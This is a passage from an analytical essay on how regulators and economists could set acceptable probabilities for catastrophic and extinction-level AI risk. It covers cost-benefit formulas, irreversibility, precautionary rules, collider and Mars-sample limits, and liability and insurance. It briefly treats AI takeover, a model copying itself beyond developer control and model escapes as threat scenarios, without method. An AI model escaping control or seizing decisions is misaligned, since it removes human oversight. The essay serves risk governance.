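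### Replies to the theorem

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) credits Horowitz and Lange, and also Karp, with the reply that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit is little help in deciding how much to spend in total. Once society has safely set aside some consumption, nobody's consumption can fall to zero, so a further unit has only a finite value. Millner proves that, under mild conditions, the best amount to set aside is more than nothing and less than everything.

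The proof requires a reserve that is certain to survive the disaster. Millner doubts that climate policy can provide one, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. When a policy only makes disasters less likely, whether the optimum is finite depends on how much the policy thins the tail of the loss distribution. AI safeguards mostly work this way. Testing a model or restricting access to it makes a disaster less likely, but doesn't create a reserve that would survive one.

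Other replies concern the utility function, the rule that turns consumption into welfare. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) attributed the problem to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure. Millner reports that he also suggested people are not willing to pay very much to avoid catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, so the standard utility function may imply more caution than people have.

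Robert Pindyck, another economist, capped how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth to the very poor. Millner notes that, depending on where the cap lies, society may even prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one. Millner tried a smooth function that resembles the standard one at high consumption but stays finite at zero, which made every answer finite. However, raising one of its parameters from 0.001 to 1 changed the worth of the guaranteed unit by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it above 1 made little further difference.

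A third group of critics cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. Costello and colleagues assumed a maximum temperature, which makes the expected loss in the climate model finite. Millner objects that consumption must reach zero at some temperature, for example when the average day is hot enough to boil blood. If relative risk aversion is 1 or more at low consumption, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite again.

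The critics have shown that the infinity comes from particular mathematical choices and that other reasonable choices remove it, but not that H is well known. Weitzman had already argued that an arbitrary cut-off replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cut-off. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. For a regulator, the dependence on the cut-off matters more than the infinity, because two analysts with the same evidence can defend targets that differ a thousandfold.

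Extinction sets a natural upper limit on the loss, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. The limit cannot be applied in Weitzman's model, which represents a catastrophe as poverty and leaves out population size. Millner considers it absurd to study worlds where consumption falls to zero without asking how many people remain. He prefers adding up how far each person's welfare lies above a fixed level, and finds that this gives catastrophes less weight in the total. The economists who have calculated an optimum for AI treat extinction more simply, as the loss of a finite number of lives, each with a finite value.

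### How much to spend on safety

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. His baseline has a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only people already alive, values each life at $10 million, or about 180 times average yearly consumption, and sets relative risk aversion at 2. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

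The figure is so high because, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response.

Jones's optimum leaves a 1 in 150 chance of extinction, compared with 4 in a billion in the earlier calculation, although both put the same dollar value on a life. No amount of spending can remove half of the risk in his model, and the other half is extremely expensive to remove. If spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk, then dividing that risk by e takes about 1.4 years' GDP. For the United States, this makes K about $40 trillion, thousands of times the $10 billion assumed earlier.

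Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. For example, the initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove varied between 0% and 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, an initial risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending, although many people would find a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction intolerable.

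### Whether to accept the risk at all

Deciding whether to build a system at all requires a full cost-benefit analysis. Jones attempted one for AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk would be worth taking. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that they risk losing.

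How much risk is worth accepting also depends on how much the economy would grow without AI. An online commentary, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, accounts for this growth and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who would become richer anyway have less to gain from taking them.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include such growth from the start. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over the main decisions and shares human goals, consumption grows by 30% a year. If it does not share them, everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be total welfare in the slow-growing world and W₁ total welfare in the fast-growing one, both discounted at 3% a year. A planner acting for everyone should accept the gamble of an AI takeover only if the probability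 of extinction is below 1 − W₀/W₁.

With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, that limit is 0.28%. It rises to 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and falls to about 0.001% at 2. The limit changes so much because a risk aversion above 1 puts a ceiling on welfare, however wealthy people become. People near that ceiling would gain little from growth compared with what they would lose from extinction. At 1 or below there is no ceiling, so enough growth can make up for a large risk. Growiec and Prettner choose 1.5 because most estimates of individual risk aversion exceed 1. They acknowledge that these estimates come from how people spread consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether the same number should apply to human extinction.

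The paper also models a risk that continues after the takeover. In one version, the yearly chance of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. With 30% growth, the yearly risk rises by the same amount every year without end, so extinction is certain to happen eventually. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should never accept such a risk, unless it is too small for the numerical method to detect. In another version, the yearly chance levels off, and the planner can accept it if it peaks at no more than about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. A continuing risk therefore has a tolerable level if it eventually stops growing. Dividing 0.009% a year by the 3% discount rate gives about 0.3%, which agrees with the figure for the single gamble.

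These limits mark the point where the benefits of AI no longer outweigh the danger. A cost-optimal target could be lower, because a planner just below the limit might still gain a great deal by reducing the risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even at a risk aversion of 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That is the most they should give up for complete safety. Actual safeguards remove only part of the risk, so the best amount to spend may be far smaller, as it is in Jones's model.

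### Discounting and future generations

The discount rate has little effect on the limit for an immediate gamble. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find a limit of 0.22% at a discount rate of 1% and 0.28% at both 3% and 5%. The limit falls to 0.08% only at their lowest discount rate, 0.2%.

Discounting has a much larger effect on dangers that arrive late. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for rapid growth if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 5%, 118 years would be enough, and at 0.2% the delay would have to exceed 3,500 years. A planner using a rate that seems moderate for a bridge could therefore accept the death of everyone alive two centuries from now. With no discounting, an endless human future has infinite value, so any chance of losing it is an infinite expected loss. In the formula,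 P* also goes to zero as γ does.

Counting people who are not yet born raises H more directly. Jones includes one future generation as large as the present population and values each of those lives twice as much, because newborns have more years ahead of them than the average adult. This raises the optimum from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Longtermists, who think protecting the distant future should be a central moral priority, would include vastly more people.

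Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a prominent longtermist argument proves too much, because it would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government cannot adopt such a policy. They add that the argument is unnecessary, since standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

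How much extra spending the longtermist argument justifies depends on how quickly safety spending reduces the risk. The bottom row of the earlier table shows the effect of counting 8 trillion lives instead of 8 billion. If each $10 billion divides the risk by the same factor, the extra lives justify another $69 billion, which the present generation could afford. If the risk falls only in inverse proportion to spending, they justify $516 trillion. A government can therefore leave open the moral question of how much future people count as long as safeguards work well. Once they stop working well, it has to face that question, because the answer determines how much the living should give up.

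### A price made for small risks

The $10 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Applying the figure to extinction takes it beyond this kind of trade, because the payments may be enormous and everyone would die together.

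The simple multiplication is unreliable when payments are large. In Jones's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP. It would be about 21% if every dollar were equally valuable, but each further dollar given up matters more to people as their consumption falls. P* = γK/H also assumes that every dollar is equally valuable, so it leads to too much spending when the cost is a large share of the economy, as in the lower rows of the table's right-hand column.

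The death of everyone may also be worse than eight billion separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner note that individuals may accept risks to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because when one person dies, others survive and have children. Millner shows that a few very cautious people can dominate a society's valuation of a shared catastrophe, even if nobody regards the catastrophe as infinitely bad. Both arguments are reasons to think the ordinary value of life is too low for this purpose, but neither provides a better number.

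Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% depends on a value of life, although they never state one in dollars. Their model compares today's consumption with a minimum below which people die. The results they report fit a ratio of about 47,000 to 1, as if someone who now spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. At that ratio, a year of life in the model is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones's $10 million per life, spread over the 40 years that an average American has left, makes each year worth between four and five times a year's consumption. Lowering the ratio to about 11 to 1 makes the two values agree and raises the limit on one-off extinction risk to about 20%. A regulator adopting 0.28% as a risk threshold would have to defend a value of life roughly a hundred times the one American agencies use.

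## Losses that happen once and cannot be repaired

The formula P* = γK/H assumes that someone repairs or rebuilds after every failure, whatever value a regulator puts on a life. JCSS considers this the only reasonable policy for almost all engineering facilities, but rebuilding is impossible after human extinction. Some smaller losses are also permanent. For example, a developer can't recall the files of a dangerous AI model once thousands of people have copied them.

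### With and without rebuilding

Engineers have long had a version of the calculation for structures that nobody replaces. Rosenblueth and Mendoza (1971), in *Reliability Optimization in Isostatic Structures*, worked out optimal reliability both for an owner who always rebuilds and for one who never does. Rackwitz (2003), in *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities*, compares the two policies. Rebuilding is natural for infrastructure, while a rocket booster serves only once. If failures strike at random with a yearly probability P, the expected loss as a lump sum is

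with rebuilding: H × P / γ

without rebuilding: H × P / (γ + P)

The extra P appears because a structure can fail only if it is still standing. The chance that it has survived falls by a fraction P each year, which reduces the weight of later years just as a higher discount rate would.

For the earlier structure, with an H of $50 million, a failure probability of 6 in a million and a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss is $10,000 with rebuilding and $9,998 without, so the cost-optimal target is practically the same. The two formulas differ noticeably only when P approaches the discount rate. At a yearly probability of 3%, the expected loss equals H with rebuilding and half of H without. For a given H, the expected loss is always smaller without rebuilding, because the disaster can happen only once.

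Irreversibility makes the target stricter by raising H. An owner who rebuilds pays for a replacement and keeps receiving its benefits. An owner who does not rebuild saves that cost but loses all the future benefits, which are worth more than the replacement cost for any structure worth replacing. Suppose $20 million of the $50 million loss is the cost of a replacement, and the structure provides benefits of $1.5 million a year, worth $50 million as a lump sum. Without rebuilding, H is the other $30 million plus the $50 million of lost benefits, or $80 million, and the target falls from 6 to just under 4 in a million.

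For existential harm, the lost benefits include everything that people now alive and all later generations would have gone on to do and enjoy.

### Learning and averaging

Rackwitz assumes that the owner rebuilds to the same design rules. He acknowledges that engineers investigate failures and redesign, but if the first design was optimal, they have no reason to change the rules. The formula therefore does not include the value of learning from failures, so the target stays the same even when learning is impossible. In practice, learning corrects mistakes in the estimate of P.

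Suppose a code writer believes that an office has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing each year, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. In a country with 100,000 offices, about 100 would collapse in the first year instead of one, and everyone would notice the error. If someone made the same mistake about a single irreversible risk, the chance of surviving fifty years would be about 95% instead of 99.95%, so fifty years without disaster would hardly show which estimate was right. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) points out that if the disaster did happen, the evidence would arrive too late to use.

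A large stock of buildings also makes expected values useful for budgeting. If the 100,000 offices do each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse per year, about 50 will collapse in fifty years, and the actual number will very probably be between 35 and 65. A government that sets aside the expected loss will have roughly the right amount. The owner of a single office, however, loses either nothing or €60 million, and neither is close to the expected loss of €600 a year. *Evaluation of Expected Utility for Decision Analysis of Structures* therefore derives separate probability distributions for the failure costs of one structure and of a group of identical ones.

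Van Dantzig had the same doubt about using averages for floods. One answer is that a government takes many unrelated risks, so its gains and losses roughly average out even if it takes each risk only once. This is a good defence of using expected value for a dam or a chemical plant, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to enjoy the gains from the other risks.

Another defence of using expected values does not depend on the decision being repeated. Rackwitz states that statistical decision theory dictates their use. Anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy the theory's standard axioms acts as if maximising the average of some measure of value. This measure can be something other than money or the number of lives, so it can treat the death of everyone as far worse than eight billion separate deaths. The axioms therefore support multiplying probabilities by losses, but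 they don't determine how large H should be.

### Whether ruin needs its own rule

Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of multiplication when the harm is total and irreversible. They call such harm ruin, after the gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. They would require anyone proposing an activity that might cause ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. A single 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable, but so may the next one. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is more than 99%. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

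The arithmetic is right if the risk stays the same each time. But if the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later risk is half the one before, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Repetition is therefore a reason to limit the total risk over time, which doesn't require forbidding every risk. An AI company that releases models frequently might defend a 1 in 10,000 risk for one release, but a hundred such releases would carry a total risk of about 1%.

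Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm should be measured by how long it lasts as well as by how much it destroys. Ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. But some benefits would be infinite by the same reasoning. If an AI system helped prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, it would have prevented an infinite loss, and comparing that with the system's own risk of ruin would give no answer.

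They face a similar objection, that genetically modified crops might prevent famine. They compare that argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that removing the source of a threat is often wiser than adding a new intervention with unknown side effects. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claimed benefits, but it doesn't show that a technology can never reduce the total risk of ruin.

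Their rule applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear energy because its accidents are local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops. By the same test, a regulator could use cost-benefit analysis for AI-assisted sabotage of one chemical plant, but not for a disease engineered with AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar priority for a different reason. Under his maxipok rule, people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued that reducing existential risk should come first for people who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. Such people do use expected values, and they give existential risk priority because the future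 they might lose is so large. Maxipok would permit a dangerous technology if it lowered the total probability of catastrophe, whereas Taleb and colleagues would not allow it.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that the rule assumes possible futures cluster at two extremes of value. Forethought's newsletter version of the essay describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Someone following Maxipok would choose this government. If a good future is worth 100, however, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

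Any rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding ruin also has to forbid ordinary activities, unless it ignores probabilities below some level. There is a tiny chance that an international flight will carry the first case of a devastating new disease, or that a university course will train the person who later creates one.

Taleb and colleagues reply that crossing a road risks only one life, and the death does not spread to everyone else. They add that the risk of setting off a global disaster by scratching one's nose is practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years. Both replies are reasonable, but the second means that the rule ignores risks below some probability, and its defenders, like the economists, then have to justify a number. The Earth's record can't provide that number for AI, which has existed for only a tiny part of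 it.

A cut-off for each activity would also be easy to evade. If the cut-off were 1 in a million, a developer could run 10,000 experiments with half that risk each, for a total risk of about 1 in 200. The cut-off would have to apply to the total risk from everything the developer does over some period.

### Colliders and human extinction

Physicists have had to decide more than once how much risk of global catastrophe to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) recounts a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Scientists had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. The scientists' analysis gave strong physical reasons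 why a runaway reaction would not happen, but it did not give a probability. Compton presumably had the war effort in mind, but nothing suggests that he considered what would have to be given up to lower the risk.

In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical piece of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea. Cosmic rays also cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Moon or a noticeable number of stars, and two groups used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. The other group's bounds, after revision, ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

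Kent multiplied these bounds by the world population of six billion. The bound of 1 in 50 million allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the bound of 1 in 100,000 allowed for 60,000. He argued that no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the first bound could not show that the experiment was safe. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that society is normally averse to large risks, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. He was criticising the standard used to reassure the public, and the true risk may well have been zero.

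He proposed several limits of his own. He would call a risk negligible only if it caused far less than one expected death, which means a probability far below 1 in 6 billion. He also interpreted British policy on nuclear waste as rejecting any yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Scaling this to the world population gives a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² a year.

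These calculations did not include the cost of safety. Kent considered it partly fair to object that he had also ignored the benefits of research, but replied that people who reject 120 certain deaths have already taken the collider's benefits into account. That is a good reply about benefits, but it doesn't address the cost of safety, because dividing a limit by the number of deaths leaves K unchanged in P* = γK/H. At $10 million a life and a 3% discount rate, a limit of 1 in a million for five deaths is cost-optimal if dividing the risk by e costs about $1,700. Kent's limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ is cost-optimal only if dividing a risk to the whole planet by e costs a similar amount. If it cost $10 million, the target would be about 5 in a trillion, 5,000 times laxer.

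Some people involved in the collider decisions preferred to compare the risk with a natural one. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and perhaps one such impact in ten would kill everyone. By this "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. The test also leaves out cost. Kent found it unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. He added that people might be able to deflect asteroids.

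Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, set a much stricter standard. He derived it from three obligations to future generations, which concern fairness, humanity's unfinished business, and keeping options open. The cost of safety is not among his criteria. The acceptable risks he calculated are all at or below 1 in 10²⁰. By the estimate above, the risk from asteroids alone in a single year is 100 billion times this limit, so humanity would fail the standard even if it never built anything dangerous. A regulator could still apply the standard to new risks only, but no conceivable test could show that an AI system met it.

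### Containing samples from Mars

European rules set a limit that engineers can check for missions that bring rocks back from Mars. The chance that a single unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger escapes into the Earth's environment must be no more than 1 in a million. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that the limit covers the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), the report behind the current rule, explains why the rule limits the chance of escape rather than the chance of harm. Engineers could calculate the chance of a leak, but nobody could calculate whether Mars has life, whether a sample would contain any, or whether it could damage life on Earth. The foundation therefore described the limit as a level of assurance against release and said it did not intend to define an acceptable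 risk. A mission exactly at the limit would meet Kent's standard of 1 in 6 billion only if far fewer than 1 in 6,000 escapes led to human extinction. Experts agreed that serious effects were unlikely but could not give a probability.

Cost affects only the permitted particle size, not the permitted probability of release. ESF considered particles below 0.01 micrometres acceptable because they are smaller than any known virus. It considered a release between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometres tolerable if the mission can't do better at reasonable cost and independent experts approve. It ruled out any release above 0.05 micrometres because the particle might carry a living microbe.

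A 2025 review kept the limit of 1 in a million. According to Stoll, the review called the figure a practical convention and recommended studying whether recent pandemics had changed public views of acceptable risk. A confirmed sign of life on Mars before the samples returned would require an immediate reassessment.

This approach would suit some AI risks better than a limit on the probability of extinction. A regulator could limit the yearly probability that someone steals a dangerous model's files, or that the model copies itself to computers outside the developer's control, without first estimating how many people would die. These probabilities would still be much harder to estimate than the chance that a sealed container leaks. Such a limit also would not reduce harm from models that companies release on purpose.

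### Limits that fall faster than deaths rise

Regulators of more ordinary hazards have to decide how much rarer large accidents should be than small ones. If the limit on yearly probability is ten times lower for an accident with ten times as many deaths, the expected number of deaths at the limit stays the same. Dutch nuclear rules are stricter, because their limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that promptly kills at least ten people, and 10,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion, for 1,000 deaths.

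The rule depends only on the number of deaths, not on cost. In P* = γK/H, it has the same effect as letting H grow with the square of the number of deaths, so each death counts 100 times as much in an accident that kills 100 times as many people. One argument for this is that a disaster with 1,000 victims may also destroy a town. However, if money for safety is limited, spending 100 times as much to prevent each death in a large accident may leave more people to die in small ones. The rule was not designed for eight billion deaths, but extended that far it gives a limit of about 2 in 10²³ a year, even stricter than Kent's limit for future lives.

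Other regulators have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues, citing a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others, report that limits for an accident killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. A yearly probability of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable by the British standard but 100 times the level that the Swiss standard treats as unacceptable.

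Few of these numbers seem to come from systematic cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. Many industries do consider cost when a risk falls between an upper and a lower limit. They require such a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means companies must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cost then affects what a company must do between the limits, but not the limits themselves.

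Maritime regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit to society should justify one expected death, using aviation as their model because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and they measured the benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture the benefits of AI, such as basic scientific advances, but still suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. The cost of safety is another reason not to copy a limit. A regulator who applied the Swiss figure to AI would be using a number chosen for tunnels, without knowing whether AI developers could meet it at any cost.

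## Losses that cannot be insured or paid as damages

In P* = γK/H, H is the harm to everyone. A developer choosing its safeguards has a financial reason to count only the part it would have to pay for. Building owners are in a similar position, although the JCSS targets count the loss to society as a whole. Liability law brings owners' incentives closer to the public's by making them pay for harm they cause to others, and insurers supply most of the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that, by some estimates, liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of such harm.

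If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, H, and could afford to, the failure probability that minimized its own costs would be the public's target, P*. If it would bear only a smaller loss, L, its private target would be γK/L, which is laxer than the public target by a factor of H/L.

### Developers with too little to lose

A company is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the compensation a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell argued that such a company takes too little care because it can't lose more than it owns.

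If an AI system killed everyone, the loss would be $8 × 10¹⁶ at the value of life used earlier. A developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most 1/80,000 of that. With a discount rate of 3% and a K of $10 billion, the public target is a yearly risk of about 4 in a billion, while the developer's private target is 3 in 10,000, or 80,000 times higher. The difference in spending is smaller. Starting from a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the developer would stop after spending about $35 billion, while meeting the public target would cost $148 billion. If the risk falls only in inverse proportion to spending, the developer would spend $58 billion instead of the public optimum of $16 trillion, leaving a yearly risk of about 1 in 600.

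The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But if the company valued the lives of 10,000 employees at $10 million each, that would add only $100 billion to its loss and make its target about 9% stricter. Some employees may value their own survival at much more than $10 million.

Whether a company can pay for smaller harms depends more on its size. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages, that most AI start-ups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if investors remained confident. Anthropic has since become much richer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, although it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. If a disaster bankrupted the company, victims might have to compete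 with its suppliers for its remaining assets.

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental law, including a study of drilling companies, that firms with limited assets take less care. He also notes, however, that a company that expects to lose everything in an accident may spend more freely on preventing one, because any money it saved would go to the victims if the accident happened. Shavell replied that this effect matters less as accidents become rarer, so it is little help with catastrophes.

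### Which AI harms insurers can cover

An insurer can cover a risk most easily if it has many similar customers whose losses are independent, can estimate how often losses happen, and could pay the largest possible claim.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a $10 million claim in any year. Their insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, more than twenty will arrive in only about one year in 600, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover them. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and one fault would affect them all at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $100 billion. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, says in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that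 insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The frequency of losses is also hard to estimate. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports a complaint by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that most AI tests measure accuracy on controlled datasets. An insurer needs to know how often a model causes losses in real use and how large those losses are.

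Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks insurers can cover a risk without knowing precisely how often losses will occur. His *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) points out that they insured satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and commercial nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They can charge more when they have less evidence. This also worked for cyber insurance, though CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed the means of verification needed to reduce customers' risk as well as price it.

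The sabotage of one chemical plant could meet the three conditions reasonably well, as long as the same model doesn't help many saboteurs at once. The harm has a maximum, and insurers could pay for it if it is not too large. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover by combining several policies.

There is no agreed maximum for the loss an engineered disease could cause. An insurer could still sell a policy that pays up to a fixed limit, but victims or the government would bear the rest. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus (capital beyond what they expect to owe) of about $1.1 trillion, which would cover less than 7% of a similar loss even if they had no other claims to pay.

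After human extinction there would be nobody to make a claim and no insurer to pay it.

### Exclusions, new policies and Anthropic's filing

In late 2025, Trout reported that ordinary business policies probably covered most small AI losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limited the payout on any single claim. He concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

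Since then, insurers have begun to withdraw from smaller AI losses as well. Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no admitted product (one that state regulators have approved for sale) to replace the lost cover. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability insurance, according to Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Many other policies still don't mention AI, which Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*) says could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has called for more nuance, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create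 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors, and cyber insurers cover fraud committed with deepfakes. These policies mostly cover fairly ordinary losses at businesses that use AI. Kalinich says insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for the companies that build the models.

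Anthropic gave a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It said that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

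Companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about remote dangers, so Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what cover it has managed to buy. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

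### Punitive damages for near misses

If a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe, it could collect more after smaller incidents that show the risk of one. Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, when a developer causes harm it can pay for through conduct that also risked harm it couldn't pay for.

Suppose a developer's practices create a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss, such as a model escaping from a test and doing moderate damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $160 million a year. If the court adds $16 billion to the damages for each near miss, the developer's expected payment of these added damages is also $160 million a year. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the $16 billion, so it would have the right incentive to prevent the catastrophe even though no court could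 collect $16 trillion from it.

At the same odds, extinction would require punitive damages of $80 trillion for each near miss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the required damages only if near misses were at least 80,000 times as common as extinction.

The proposal also fails if no near miss comes first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that it would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. In an online comment, he acknowledges that developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. He suggests making damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the warning event is correlated with the risk of the catastrophe. That would help, but a court would have to estimate the connection between an event that has happened and one that never has.

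In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do this consistently. He adds that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than improving their safeguards.

### Compulsory insurance

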